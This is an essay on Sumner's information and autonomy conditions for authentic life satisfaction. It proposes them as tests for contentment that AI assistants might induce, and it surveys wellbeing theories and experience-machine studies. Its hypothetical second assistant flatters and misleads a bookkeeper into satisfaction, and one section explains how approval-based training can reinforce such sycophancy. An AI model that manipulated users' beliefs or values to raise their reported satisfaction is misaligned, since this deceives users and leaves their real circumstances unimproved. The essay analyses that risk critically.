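# Authenticity Conditions on Life Satisfaction as a Test for Manipulated Contentment

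## Why reported satisfaction is not enough

Life satisfaction is a person's positive evaluation of their life as a whole. Researchers usually measure it with a single question, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life, nowadays?", answered on a scale from 0 to 10. The question is cheap to include in a survey, and nearly everyone answers it. The British Treasury now uses life satisfaction as its main measure when appraising how policies affect wellbeing, as the philosopher Michael Plant notes in *Can I get a little less life satisfaction, please?* (2025). Wellbeing, or welfare, is how well a life goes for the person living it. Some philosophers hold that it consists in life satisfaction, so long as the satisfaction is informed and rests on the person's own standards, meaning the values and expectations by which they judge their life.

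Those two conditions matter for AI assistants, which people consult about work, money and relationships. An assistant can raise a user's life satisfaction score by helping to improve the user's circumstances, but also by changing what the user believes about those circumstances or expects of them.

A hypothetical bookkeeper rates her life at 5 out of 10. Her employer has not raised her pay in six years, and she would like to retrain. In one case, an assistant goes through the cost of an evening course with her, finds a grant she had missed and helps her rehearse a conversation about her salary. Six months later she has a raise and a place on the course, and she rates her life at 7. In another case, a different assistant responds to her complaints by telling her that her employer values her, that loyalty like hers is rare, and that wanting more makes people miserable. Six months later nothing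 has changed at work, but she rates her life at 7 in this case too. Rewording the survey question more carefully would not distinguish the two cases, because she is equally satisfied in both. Whether the second assistant did her any good depends on what wellbeing is.

### Theories of wellbeing

Philosophers of wellbeing ask what benefits a person in itself, as opposed to what merely leads to a benefit. Heathwood's *Happiness and Well-Being*, an introduction to the field, gives the example of a lottery win. If the winner loses all the money in a foolish investment, the win did no good, so the value of winning must come from something else that usually follows. Theories of wellbeing disagree about what that is. Most philosophers, following Derek Parfit, recognise three kinds of theory, and life satisfaction is a less familiar fourth.

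Hedonism holds that wellbeing is pleasure and the absence of pain. It is most plausible for severe pain, which makes a life worse whatever else is going on. But Sumner (1992), in *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure*, points out that lobotomy patients often report that they still feel pain but no longer mind it, which suggests that the harm comes from minding the pain. A better-known difficulty is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives anyone inside it whatever experiences they like, along with the belief that they are real. If all that matters is how experiences feel, nobody has a reason to stay out of the machine. A hedonist would also have no objection to the second assistant, provided the bookkeeper's days feel as pleasant as they would have with the first.

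Desire theories hold that wellbeing consists in getting what you want. Parfit objects with the example of a drug that causes a strong craving every morning, supplied free for life. The addict gets what he wants every day and is no better off for it. Parfit proposes counting only desires about one's life as a whole, and Plant argues that the life satisfaction theory is really this revised desire theory. Sumner worries that a desire can be fulfilled without the person ever knowing, even after their death, and it is hard to see how that benefits them. Desire theories also give an odd result for the bookkeeper, because once her second assistant has talked her out of wanting to retrain, she no longer has a desire to retrain that could go unfulfilled.

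Objective list theories hold that several things are good for people whether or not they care about them. James Griffin's list, for example, includes accomplishment, autonomy, understanding, enjoyment and deep personal relations. Such a theory easily distinguishes the two assistants, because the first bookkeeper has accomplished something and understands her position better. But it also implies that people benefit from things they get nothing out of. Heathwood describes Ira, an autistic man who kept up friendships through his twenties because people had told him he should. He didn't enjoy them, never needed his friends for anything, and wondered afterwards why he had not let them go sooner. It is hard to believe that those friendships were good for him. Parfit sketched a compromise, on which a person benefits only when they have one of the listed goods and strongly want it.

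The life satisfaction theory says that wellbeing consists in a person's own overall verdict on their life. Philosophers justify this by appealing to subjectivism, the view that people decide for themselves what makes their lives go well. Plant argues that they cannot instead appeal to the fact that satisfaction feels good, because then every other pleasant feeling ought to count as well and the theory would turn back into hedonism. Plant (2025), in *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, an earlier draft of the same argument, illustrates the appeal of subjectivism with a struggling artist. She is poor, galleries keep rejecting her, and she would be happier as an accountant, but she insists that giving up painting would make her life worse. Telling her that she is wrong about her own good sounds presumptuous. Peter Railton called an account of a person's good "intolerably alienated" if it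 might fail to engage that person.

Subjectivists want the person's own view of their life to be authoritative. The bookkeeper with the soothing assistant is a problem for this position, because the bookkeeper's own view is a satisfaction rating of 7 out of 10.

### Sumner's theory

L. W. Sumner, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, tried to preserve people's authority over their own wellbeing without accepting every judgment they might make about it. In a 1992 article, he set two requirements for a theory of wellbeing. The first is that something can make a person's life better or worse only if it affects their experience, a requirement he thinks desire theories fail. The second is that wellbeing must depend on more than how things seem to the person. People who discover that their achievements, or the affection of those around them, were an elaborate deception react with hurt and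 anger, and Sumner takes this as evidence that they cared about what was actually true. He admitted in the article that he had no definitive account that met both requirements, but he gave one in his book *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996).

Sumner's book starts from happiness in the sense of having a happy life. This consists of judging that your life is going well for you, taking everything into account, and feeling satisfied or fulfilled by it. A person can have one without the other. Daniel Haybron, whom Plant quotes, imagines philosophers of permanently low mood who still judge their lives worthwhile. Sumner adds that happiness amounts to wellbeing only when it is authentic, which requires the satisfaction to be informed and autonomous.

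*What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?* (Petersen 2008) retells the case of the deceived businessman, which motivates the information condition. At the end of his life, a man believes that his family loves him, his community respects him and his firm is thriving. But his wife cheated on him, his children were nice to him so that they could borrow the car, his neighbours feigned respect because he gave donations, and his partner has been embezzling from the firm, which will soon go bankrupt. Hedonism implies that his life went better than most. On Sumner's theory, his satisfaction counts only if it would survive his learning the facts that matter to him. If he learned everything, he might call his life a farce, or he might shrug and say that it was great anyway, and Sumner leaves that judgment to him.

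Amartya Sen wrote of the hopeless beggar, the landless labourer and the dominated housewife, who learn to take pleasure in small mercies because they could not otherwise carry on. Philosophers call a preference that has shrunk to fit poor circumstances an adaptive preference. Sen concluded that neither happiness nor fulfilled desire can measure how badly off such people are, and Sumner himself regarded the problem as the main reason for doubting any subjective theory. Requiring people to be informed does not solve this problem, because the beggar already knows how poor he is. Sumner's diagnosis, in a passage that Petersen quotes, is that such people have "never had the opportunity to form their own values at all". He therefore adds an autonomy condition, under which satisfaction counts only if the standards behind it are the person's own and not a product of indoctrination or exploitation.

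Heathwood offers subjectivists a reply to Sen that needs no extra condition. Hardly anyone who lives as a beggar is wholly untroubled by it, so a beggar who finds steady work will nearly always be better off even by his own standards. That seems right about destitution, but it is much less reassuring about the bookkeeper, whose circumstances are only mediocre and who could quite easily stop minding them.

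Sumner's conditions do give a reason to object to her second assistant. It told her that her employer values her. If that is false, and she would be less satisfied if she found out, her satisfaction is uninformed. The assistant also taught her to see ambition as a source of misery, so she may no longer be judging her life by her own values. Induced contentment is satisfaction produced by an influence that makes it fail at least one of the conditions. The first assistant also influenced her, but she could learn everything it had done and be no less pleased with her raise.

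Small children and animals can meet neither condition, but Sumner requires authentic judgment only of beings with the mental capacities for it. To have a wellbeing, other beings need only be able to experience their lives as agreeable or disagreeable, and the most primitive form of this ability is the capacity for pleasure and pain. Every sentient creature therefore has a wellbeing, while plants and people who have permanently lost consciousness do not.

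### Plant's objections

Plant thinks the more basic mistake is letting a person's own verdict settle how well their life is going. Suppose you decided yesterday that all that matters is having studied some philosophy, which you have done. Today you decide that all that matters is being King of England, which you are not. If wellbeing is your own verdict on your life, you had the best possible life yesterday and have the worst possible life today, although only your opinion has changed. Plant calls this whimsicality. The earlier draft uses the term automaximisation, because anyone who wants maximum wellbeing need only decide that they have it.

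A theory of wellbeing has to hold up in imagined cases, so the objection stands even if nobody lives like this. If the theory were true, people *should* live like this, since rating their lives more highly would be the easiest way to improve them. Plant's draft applies the same reasoning to policy, where governments could stop trying to make people richer and simply encourage them to rate their lives more highly. That would be laborious for a government, but an assistant that talks to its user every evening is well placed to do it.

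Plant accepts that a subjectivist may impose Sumner's two conditions, because they restrict how people reach a verdict on their lives and leave open what the verdict is. For the same reason, he thinks they do not help as a defence. Someone might decide, for example, that their life is going superbly because Paris is the capital of France. The belief is true and nobody has manipulated them, so their verdict meets both conditions.

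A subjectivist can reply that the person has to be sincere, and that hardly anyone can come to care about such a thing by trying. Plant answers with the example of a gay man, raised in a deeply religious family, who believes his actions are wrong and cannot shake that belief, although he would like to. If sincere beliefs determine wellbeing, his life goes badly. But it is then unclear in what sense we are the authorities on our own wellbeing, since we cannot control some of the beliefs that determine it.

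This dilemma is weaker than it looks. Sumner's account of happiness requires a feeling of fulfilment as well as a judgment, and Plant himself observes, in defence of hedonism, that wishing to be happy does not make you happy. The same is surely true of feeling fulfilled. A person who declares that Paris has made their life superb has made the judgment but still lacks the feeling. Plant mentions the feeling but says he is unclear how to interpret it, and his argument addresses only the judgment. The religious man absorbed his standard as a child, so the autonomy condition might discount his low opinion of his life. It is hard to say whether such an upbringing deprives a person of their own values, but Sumner need not simply accept the man's verdict.

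Part of the objection remains. If someone gradually and sincerely comes to feel, as well as judge, that life is excellent because of Paris, Sumner has to say that this person's life is going well. *Authentic Happiness* (2010) reaches the related conclusion that Sumner's description of the authenticity conditions commits him to an extreme form of subjectivism. Plant adapts a question from Plato's *Euthyphro*: is my life going well because I judge that it is, or do I judge that it is because it's going well? Anyone who gives the second answer needs some independent idea of what a good life contains, and so is no longer a subjectivist. A subjectivist who gives the first answer must accept a few strange cases and some more ordinary ones, such as a bookkeeper who has authentic satisfaction after lowering her own sights, knowingly and without prompting.

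Plant's other objection concerns beings that cannot judge their lives as a whole. A dog that is set on fire suffers horribly, but it does not think less of its life as a whole, because it has no thoughts about it. If wellbeing consists in such judgments, burning the dog does not make it worse off. The same problem arises for infants and some people with cognitive disabilities. Sumner appeals to sentience, but Plant replies that sentience is enough for liking or disliking parts of a life and falls well short of what Sumner himself calls "prudential stocktaking".

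Defenders have several possible replies, most of them weak. They could insist that all sentient creatures assess their lives, but giant pandas and sea lions don't even recognise themselves in a mirror. They could appeal to how the dog would judge his life if he could, but a dog with that ability would be a very different animal, and one could use the same method to work out the wellbeing of Mount Everest. They could also accept the conclusion, since moral theories have overturned intuitions about animals before, but this requires more confidence in the theory than the whimsicality objection allows.

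The most promising solution is to count pleasant and unpleasant experience for every sentient being, and whole-life satisfaction only for those capable of it. Sumner's view is close to this. Plant objects that such an account makes happiness good for some beings whether or not they judge it to be, which subjectivists deny. The earlier draft adds that somewhere in human ancestry, a parent whose wellbeing consisted only of happiness must have had a child with a different kind of wellbeing, although the two were almost exactly alike.

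Plant is right, then, that life satisfaction cannot be the whole of wellbeing for everyone. This is only a small problem for a test meant for adults. But with an assistant inside a toy for four-year-olds, there would be no judgment of life satisfaction to which the two conditions could apply, so its makers would have to ask whether the child enjoys her days.

### What training on approval rewards

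Developers of assistants begin with a model that has learned to continue text, and such a model has no particular tendency to be useful. A common way to give it one is to train it on human approval, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model writes two answers to the same request and a person picks the one they prefer. After many thousands of these choices, the developer trains a preference model, a separate model that predicts which answers people prefer. It gives each answer a score, and the developer fits the scores so that the chance of a person's preferring answer A to answer B comes out as

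1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

Equal scores mean that people are equally likely to choose either answer, and a higher score for A means that more people would choose it. The assistant then writes many answers, the preference model scores them, and training uses the scores as rewards, adjusting the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward when the assistant's writing drifts far from how it wrote before, which discourages gibberish that happens to score well. Some also use public feedback, such as thumbs-up ratings on answers.

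When people choose between two answers, their choice does not record why they made it. They may prefer an answer because it solved their problem, because it agreed with them, or because it made them feel better about a problem it left unsolved. Each of these raises the answer's score, and training reinforces whatever raises the score. A model can therefore learn sycophancy, meaning agreement or flattery that the evidence does not justify, even if nobody intended it.

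Training can turn a mild preference among raters into a much stronger tendency in the assistant. As an illustration, suppose the bookkeeper asks whether her employer values her, and 60 raters in 100 prefer a warm reassurance to an answer that says six years without a raise is a bad sign. Under the formula, the reassurance scores about 0.41 higher. Suppose also that the untrained assistant was equally likely to give either answer, and that the penalty for drifting has a weight of 0.1. The policy that earns the most reward after the penalty then multiplies the odds of the reassuring answer by e^(0.41/0.1), or about 58, so the assistant gives the reassurance about 98 times in 100. Real training doesn't fully reach this result, but it moves in that direction.

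Developers can instruct raters to check facts and mark down flattery. This works for a claim about tax law but works badly here, because the rater has never met the employer and cannot see what happens to the bookkeeper.

Approval of an answer also captures much less than satisfaction with a life, so a developer might hope to get a better measure by tracking life satisfaction over time. The company could ask users the 0-to-10 question, ask it again six months later, and use the change as the reward. Both of the bookkeeper's assistants would then receive the same reward of 2.

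## Checking whether satisfaction is informed

If the soothing assistant misled the bookkeeper, the information condition is a reason not to give the assistant the full reward of 2. But Sumner never gave the condition a short definition, and his text supports two versions, which give the same result in most cases but not all.

### Two readings of the condition

On the false-belief reading, satisfaction is informed if it does not rest on false beliefs about the parts of life that matter to the person. Petersen uses this reading in his formal statement of the condition. When he explains how much a person needs to know, he turns to the stability reading, on which satisfaction is informed if learning more would not change it. Hawkins also describes Sumner's condition this way in *Well-Being, Autonomy, and the Horizon Problem* (2008).

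Write S(K) for the rating a person gives her life when K is everything she believes about it. Let K* be what she would believe after learning every relevant fact and giving up whatever contradicted it. On the stability reading, her satisfaction is informed when

S(K*) = S(K).

K* has to include all the relevant facts at once, because a single true fact can mislead. A woman who learns only that her husband has been meeting a colleague in secret may think much less of her marriage until she learns that they were planning her birthday party.

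The deceived businessman, whose family, neighbours and partner all fooled him, shows where the two readings differ. Suppose he rates his life 9 out of 10 but would rate it 3 if he learned the truth. His satisfaction then fails on both readings. But if he would still rate it 9, it fails only on the false-belief reading. Something similar happened to Sumner himself. Mathison (2018) recounts in *Asymmetries and Ill-Being* that Sumner was religious as a young man and later stopped believing in God, but did not conclude that his years as a believer had gone badly.

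The readings also differ when someone is missing a relevant fact but believes nothing false. Suppose the bookkeeper has never wondered what other firms pay. They pay a third more, and she would be less satisfied if she knew. On the false-belief reading, her satisfaction still counts as informed. An assistant could therefore keep her content by leaving things out and still pass the test, as long as it never told her anything untrue.

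The stability reading is closer to what Sumner wanted. He considered requiring that people's beliefs be justified, but rejected the idea in a passage quoted in *A Critique of Sumner's Account of Welfare* (Tupa, 2010). He argued that this requirement would dictate how much people should care about falling short of an ideal view of things. He objected to requiring true beliefs on similar grounds.

### Which facts count

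*Happiness and Ignorance* (2018), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, lists things a happy person may not know: her friends may be in trouble, acquaintances may criticise her in private, and she may have an undetected illness. The post concludes that people are only ever satisfied when their information is incomplete or misleading. If informed satisfaction required knowing every unwelcome fact, hardly anyone's satisfaction would be informed.

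Sumner counts only facts about "sectors of her life which clearly matter to her", so the person decides what is relevant. Suppose the businessman cares about his family and his firm but not much about what the neighbours think. Learning the truth about his family lowers his satisfaction from 9 to 5, and learning of the embezzlement lowers it to 3. Learning that the neighbours feigned their respect doesn't change it further, even if someone else would find that insulting.

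A person could be wrong about whether an illusion would matter to him. A man who has always said he doesn't care what the neighbours think may be mortified to hear what they do think. Sumner writes that an illusion matters to the extent that the person "decides (or would decide) to make it matter", which doesn't distinguish a prediction made in ignorance from a reaction to the facts. The reaction seems the better guide, since the information condition was supposed to correct ignorance.

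Tupa distinguishes several ways to interpret the condition and argues that Sumner's own arguments support a slightly but significantly different theory. On this view, a criterion of wellbeing should at least guide someone ideally placed to know the facts, much as utilitarianism could guide someone who foresaw every consequence. One interpretation fails that requirement. Another, which relies on desires, has the advantage of covering infants and people whose culture has no concept of welfare. It would also make it easier to explain why the affair matters, since the businessman presumably wants his wife to be faithful whether or not anyone asks him how he would react. But it would bring Sumner much closer to the desire theories he set out to replace.

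### How much ignorance costs

If the condition were all-or-nothing, a rating of 9 that would slip to 8.9 would count for as little as one that would collapse to 3. Sumner's talk of the extent to which an illusion matters suggests a sliding scale instead, and Mathison interprets him as discounting satisfaction by however much the truth would bother the person. A general version is

W = S(K) − d × [S(K) − S(K*)],

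where W is wellbeing and d is a number from 0 to 1. If d is 0, ignorance costs nothing and wellbeing is simply reported satisfaction. If d is 1, as it is for Sumner, wellbeing is the rating the person would give if informed, and the businessman's is 3.

This has the odd consequence that the businessman's wellbeing stays the same when he finds out and his rating drops to 3. Mathison imagines him telling his story to a bartender, who replies that he is no worse off now than before he found out. Setting d at one half would avoid this, because his wellbeing would be 6 during the deception and 3 afterwards. But a philosopher would then be choosing how much being deceived matters. Sumner wanted each person to decide that, and some people mind far more than others.

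Another repair is to keep d at 1 but specify more carefully what the businessman is rating. Once he knows, his life includes humiliation and a divorce lawyer, which it didn't before. Suppose that, once informed, he rates the life he led during the deception 4 and his life after the discovery 3. The bartender is then wrong, but only by a point. A disclosure test, in which people learn the relevant facts and then give their rating again, would have to separate these two ratings.

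Ignorance can also make people less satisfied than they would otherwise be. In another of Mathison's examples, Tina comes fourth in an Olympic race. She is happy because it is her best result, but she doesn't know that officials are about to disqualify all three runners ahead of her for doping. Sumner told Mathison that in such a case he would adjust wellbeing upwards. That gives Tina a benefit she has not yet felt, although Sumner says nothing can make a life better or worse without affecting the person's experience. Mathison points out that discounting the businessman's satisfaction breaks the same rule, since his experience hasn't changed either.

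Sumner could weaken the rule so that only benefits have to enter a person's experience. An example from the philosopher David Boonin, which Tupa cites, gives independent reason to do so. Boonin takes for granted that a rape makes the victim worse off even if she never learns of it. Under the weaker rule, a person's wellbeing is the lower of S(K) and S(K*). The businessman's satisfaction still loses most of its value, and Tina's good news does her no good until she hears it.

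### People who would rather not know

Petersen suspects that more people would hesitate to deny that the businessman's life is going well if he had asked not to be told about certain parts of it, perhaps because knowing might spoil what he now enjoys.

Some people who say they would rather not know the facts would not mind them. The condition does not discount their satisfaction, as Mathison explains, and a person untroubled by the thought of being on an experience machine right now loses nothing by being on one. Many people will insist that such a life is still worse, which is a drawback of letting individuals decide. More often, though, someone who would rather not know is afraid that he would mind. His wish to avoid the facts is then some evidence that S(K*) is well below S(K).

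The hardest case is a man who would be devastated to learn the truth, but who believes that what you don't know can't hurt you. It seems wrong for a subjectivist to penalise him for a shock he has taken care to avoid, but his informed rating of the years of ignorance need not include the shock. His satisfaction counts if, once the shock has passed, he says that those were good years and he wishes nobody had told him, but not if he says he was a fool to look away. Sumner asks who we are to dictate that the solace someone finds in a comforting fantasy should count for nothing. On this version of his theory, the man's own informed judgment decides whether it counts. His preference for ignorance is a good reason not to force the facts on him, but it doesn't settle how well his life is going.

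### Petersen's objections

Petersen's main counterexample to Sumner concerns misery. You are walking to a shop when a stranger points a gun at your head, says he will kill you when he has counted to ten, and begins to count. At ten he walks away. The gun was a toy, and you would have run off if you had known. Petersen argues that, because you lacked a fact that mattered, Sumner cannot say you were badly off while the man was counting. You would first have to learn about the toy and then decide whether you were. Yet those were some of the worst moments of your life. Petersen adds that, if wellbeing depends on facts we may never learn, none of us knows whether our lives contain any.

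The worry about knowledge is the weaker part of this objection. The businessman doesn't know whether his marriage is good, so it would be surprising if he could be certain how well his life was going. Sumner also has an answer to the gun example. Petersen imagines how the ten seconds would have felt to someone who knew the gun was a toy. But an informed victim looking back can rate the seconds as they actually felt, and nearly everyone would say they were dreadful.

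Mathison gives a harder example. Frank is in love with Jim and seriously depressed because he wrongly believes that Jim does not love him. He would be overjoyed to learn the truth. If misery based on a false belief counts for less, as happiness does, then Frank is doing much better than he thinks. Mathison finds this implausible, as most people would, and holds that until Frank learns the truth, he is as badly off as he would be if Jim really did not love him. Sumner wrote in his book that extending his theory to unhappiness was straightforward, but he has since told Mathison that it is more complicated.

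Taking the lower of S(K) and S(K*) solves the problem, because Frank's own low rating then stands. Mathison considers applying the condition only to happiness but doubts that Sumner can justify this. If the condition is meant to ensure that people are assessing their actual lives, it should apply to misery too. This objection has some force against a complete theory of wellbeing, but it matters much less to someone looking for induced contentment, who has no need to discount anyone's misery.

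Petersen also asks what happens when people change their minds. Suppose you spend your twenties happy but deceived. In your forties you know the truth and conclude that your twenties went badly. In your sixties you know the same facts, but your values have changed, and you conclude that your twenties went well. Both verdicts are informed and autonomous, and Sumner does not say which is authoritative. Petersen suggests that he could accept the latest verdict. But then how well your twenties went could keep changing until you died, and would finally depend on your outlook shortly before death.

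In this example the facts stay the same and only the values change. Since the information condition concerns facts, it seems better to hold the standards fixed and ask how you would have rated your twenties, by the standards you had at the time, if you had known the truth. Your later verdicts would be evidence about the answer but would no longer settle it. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* draws a similar distinction between theories on which satisfied preferences constitute welfare and theories on which they are only evidence for it. To accept this change, Sumner would have to give up his view that there is no right answer to how we should reassess our past. It would also be hard to find out what rating a person would have given by standards she no longer has.

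Petersen's last objection combines the information condition with welfarism, the view that wellbeing is all that matters morally, which Sumner also defends. In Petersen's example, you have time to visit only one of two dying acquaintances. The first would be very happy to see you, because he wrongly believes you like him. If he knew you had come only to avoid a bad conscience, he would say the visit had done him no good. The second knows you don't like him and would enjoy your visit a little. Sumner's views imply that you should count only the second man's mild enjoyment and give the first man's happiness no weight.

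Petersen suggests two replies Sumner could make. Sumner could say that happiness matters morally even when it isn't wellbeing, but he would then have to give up welfarism. Or he could say that uninformed happiness contributes something to wellbeing, in which case being informed is no longer strictly necessary. The second reply seems to give up less. Any value of d below 1 gives the deceived man's happiness some weight. Counting pleasant experience alongside life satisfaction also does this, and Plant's argument about dogs and infants already gave some reason to count it.

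Neither change would make the bookkeeper's two assistants equally good. Suppose the soothed bookkeeper would still rate her life at 5 if she knew what her employer really thought of her. With d at one half, her wellbeing rises from 5 to 6, while the wellbeing of the bookkeeper who gets the raise rises from 5 to 7.

### The trouble with full information

Desire theorists faced the problem of ignorance too. Many hold that a person's good is whatever she would want for herself if she were fully rational and informed. As Hawkins describes it, Richard Brandt's theory of rational desire limits this information to the accepted science of the person's day, logic, and whatever is supported by publicly accessible evidence, including what other people say about themselves.

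Brandt's limit would work well enough for the businessman's firm, since an accountant could find the missing money, but it is less reliable for his family. If his wife would deny the affair and has left no trace of it, there may be no publicly accessible evidence of it. A condition with Brandt's limit would then treat his satisfaction with his marriage as informed.

Most desire theorists set no such limit. David Sobel and Connie Rosati object that the idea of a fully informed person may be incoherent. To compare every life open to her, a person would need to know what each is like to live. But some lives, such as a sheltered life whose charm depends on knowing nothing else, can be appreciated only by someone who has not lived the others. Anyone who knew all this would also be very different from the person whose good is in question, so it is unclear why her preferences should determine what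 is good for that person.

Sumner's condition is far more modest. The businessman needs to learn only a few facts about his own life, and he would still be recognisably himself afterwards. But the problems return if the relevant facts include a person's opportunities. Hawkins discusses Celie, the heroine of Alice Walker's *The Color Purple*, who stays for years with a husband who beats her. Celie knows that women can leave their husbands, but she has only a vague idea of how a woman manages alone, and after years of being told she is stupid, she greatly underestimates what she could do.

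If facts like these are relevant, Celie's K* has to include a lot about lives she has never led, and some of what Sobel and Rosati say applies. If they are irrelevant, the bookkeeper's satisfaction could be informed even though nobody had told her about the grant. A reasonable compromise is to include any opportunity that somebody could explain to her in an ordinary conversation. Hawkins doubts that facts alone would be enough for Celie, who might learn what she could achieve and still not value it.

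### The hedonist's reply

A hedonist rejects the information condition. According to the Blog of the APA, happiness based on false beliefs is real happiness, since only the beliefs are false, and a person who never finds out remains happy. Sumner could accept this, because he agrees that the businessman is happy and denies only that his happiness amounts to wellbeing. *Knowing What's Good for You*, from the London School of Economics, gives the hedonist view of wellbeing itself, which is that a deceived woman called Delphine has a very good life as long as she never learns of the deception.

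Petersen, drawing on the philosopher Fred Feldman, suggests why people resist this conclusion. In real life, victims of such an elaborate deception would usually find out, because most people are poor actors and accidents happen. So when we try to imagine the businessman's life, we can't help imagining the misery of finding out, although he never does and so never feels it.

Ordinary speakers seem to distinguish happiness from a good life. When they read about someone unaware of a betrayal, the betrayal makes little difference to whether they call the person happy, but it affects whether they say the person is doing well or has a good life. In *Deceived Businessman*, Weijers (2017) sets out the thought experiment like a scientific experiment, with hypotheses, a scenario and people's judgments as data, and asks whether it suits its purpose. Most of the surveys, though, have used the experience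 machine.

### Experiments on the experience machine

Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974) asks whether to plug into the machine for life. Nozick expected people to refuse, and most do. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) put the choice to 79 first-year philosophy and marketing students, and 66 (84%) chose reality. But by his count, about a third of those who refused gave reasons that broke the rules of the thought experiment, such as a worry that the machine might malfunction. Others cited responsibilities to other people, a moral reason that has little to do with their own wellbeing.

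Felipe De Brigard reversed the question by asking students to imagine learning that their whole life so far had taken place inside a machine, and then to choose whether to stay or leave. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 54% wanted to return to their real life when told nothing about it, 13% (3 of 24) when told they were really in a maximum security prison, and 50% when told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people mostly prefer whatever life they already have, a tendency called status quo bias. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he still defends this explanation and adds that risk aversion may also contribute.

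His groups were small, and his version has its own bias, because the machine is now the status quo. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, also points out that many more students wanted to leave for Monaco than for prison. One would expect this if people care about both pleasure and reality and will give up some of one for the other.

Weijers tried to eliminate the influence of the status quo by asking about a stranger, Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine. About 55% of 77 students said the machine would be best for him from now on. In an earlier survey with slightly different wording, 75 of 124 students said the same, compared with 45 of 93 when that survey left out Boris's divided past. According to Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions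 and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, hedonists have inferred from such findings that there is no widespread intuition against their theory.

That inference is hasty, because the machine offered Boris much more pleasure. Rowland rewrote the case so that both lives would be equally happy and gave it to 81 people recruited online. Seventy-three (90%) said Boris should choose the real life. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had either ticked the wrong box or thought it would be safer or more pleasant. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* calls the study badly flawed because participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland replies that people with no preference should have split about evenly between the boxes, and that only one of the 73 said it made no difference. This reply is fair but incomplete, because someone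 who is nearly sure that only pleasure matters still has a reason to choose reality when both lives are equally happy. The result therefore suggests that most people give reality some weight, but it doesn't show how much.

Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that 29% of people chose pleasure when an experience machine supplied it and 53% when a pill did, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of their study. The pill changes how people feel but leaves their perception of the world intact, so someone who takes it need not believe anything false. The study is therefore better evidence of whether people want their feelings to fit their circumstances than of how they view deception.

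Professional philosophers do not seem to be much better at these questions. In *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, Löhr (2018) found that their answers to different versions were only slightly more consistent than other people's. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the laypeople had misread or resisted some part of the story. People can also take questions about a good life to be about morality, so Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues begin their experiments in *The Folk Theory of Well-Being* by separating a life that is good for the person living it from a morally good one.

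Disagreement among participants is more of a problem for Nozick than for Sumner. Nozick needed a widely shared judgment that reality matters, whereas Sumner expects people to differ and lets each person's view apply to their own life. On Sumner's view, the students who would happily plug in are people who would still be satisfied if they knew the truth.

Wording effects are a more serious problem for Sumner. Some people who refuse the machine for themselves would still advise a stranger to enter it, and the share who favour reality varies greatly with the details of the scenario. If people's views about illusion are this unstable, asking them in advance how much they would mind being deceived is a poor way to estimate S(K*). It would be safer to tell them something true about their own lives and see what happens to their ratings.

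## Checking whether the standards are the person's own

Telling people the truth about their lives makes no difference if they already know it, as Sen's contented beggar does. In the passage that Hawkins quotes, Sen complains that measuring wellbeing by happiness distorts deprivation "in a specific and biased way". The people who adjust most to hardship tend to be those with the most of it, so their ratings come out too high. This bias remains even in a large group, where random errors would roughly cancel out.

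A person's rating depends on her standards as well as her beliefs, so it is better to write it as S(K, V), where V stands for her standards. The information condition replaces K with K* and leaves V unchanged. Suppose a woman whose community expects wives to eat last rates her life 6 out of 10. After learning how women live elsewhere, she still rates it 6 because she thinks those women neglect their duties. One of those women would rate the same life 3. The facts determine what belongs in K*, but nothing comparable determines which standards should replace V.

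Sumner avoids choosing a replacement. His autonomy condition requires only that the standards be the person's own. If the woman's standards fail the condition, he has a reason to disregard her 6 but no number to replace it with.

### How preferences adapt

Sen writes that people in desperate circumstances suppress their suffering to survive. Hawkins points out that this sounds like people hiding facts from themselves, in which case full information might be enough after all. Jon Elster's account of adaptive preferences has a similar ambiguity. It takes its name from the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. That fox has a false belief, which tasting a grape would correct. But a fox who came to think that wanting grapes was undignified could learn that they were sweet and still think no better of them.

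Sumner is concerned with the second fox, or, as he puts it, with "the malleability of people's personal values". Hawkins illustrates this by developing Sen's example of the dominated housewife. The housewife grew up believing that a wife should answer to her husband. Food is scarce and the men and boys eat first, so she is malnourished and usually exhausted, and she is often lonely. Learning everything about the lives she could lead elsewhere might change her values if they rested on a factual mistake, such as a belief that women are less intelligent. It might also show her that she cannot be both obedient and comfortable. But her values need not rest on such a mistake, and if she has to choose between obedience and comfort, she may well choose obedience.

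One might say that her values are not her own because they came from outside her, and Elster seems to suggest something like this. Colburn (2015), in *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective*, reports that Elster described adaptation as a "purely causal process" whose source is not in the person, and contrasted it with strategies people consciously adopt to free themselves from a desire. The contrast is useful. A man who cannot have children and deliberately builds a life around other things has done something different from a man who one day finds that he no longer cares about having them.

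Colburn argues that outside causes cannot make a preference defective, because every preference has them. For example, hearing Handel makes him want to hear more. The influence of other people doesn't make a preference defective either. If a friend lends you a recording to get you hooked on her favourite composer, there is nothing wrong with your new taste, and an addiction can be bad for you even if nobody encouraged it. Colburn also describes a woman who responds to sexism at work by giving up her ambition to run the company, and who now sincerely prefers a less powerful job. Her preference deserves a second look, but nothing so far distinguishes it from his taste for Handel.

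### Christman's historical test

Sumner did not commit himself to a theory of what makes values a person's own, but he thought John Christman's the most promising. Christman accepts that nobody invents their own values from nothing. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), he therefore proposed looking at how a person acquired a value and whether she would have gone along with it. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his conditions, and Hawkins explains how they work. To apply them to a value that someone holds:

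1. Find out whether she acquired the value in conditions that prevented her from reflecting, such as hypnosis.
2. If she was able to reflect, ask whether she resisted the value as it developed, or would have resisted it if she had paid attention to what was happening.
3. If she was unable to reflect, ask whether she would have resisted it if she had been free of those conditions and had paid attention.

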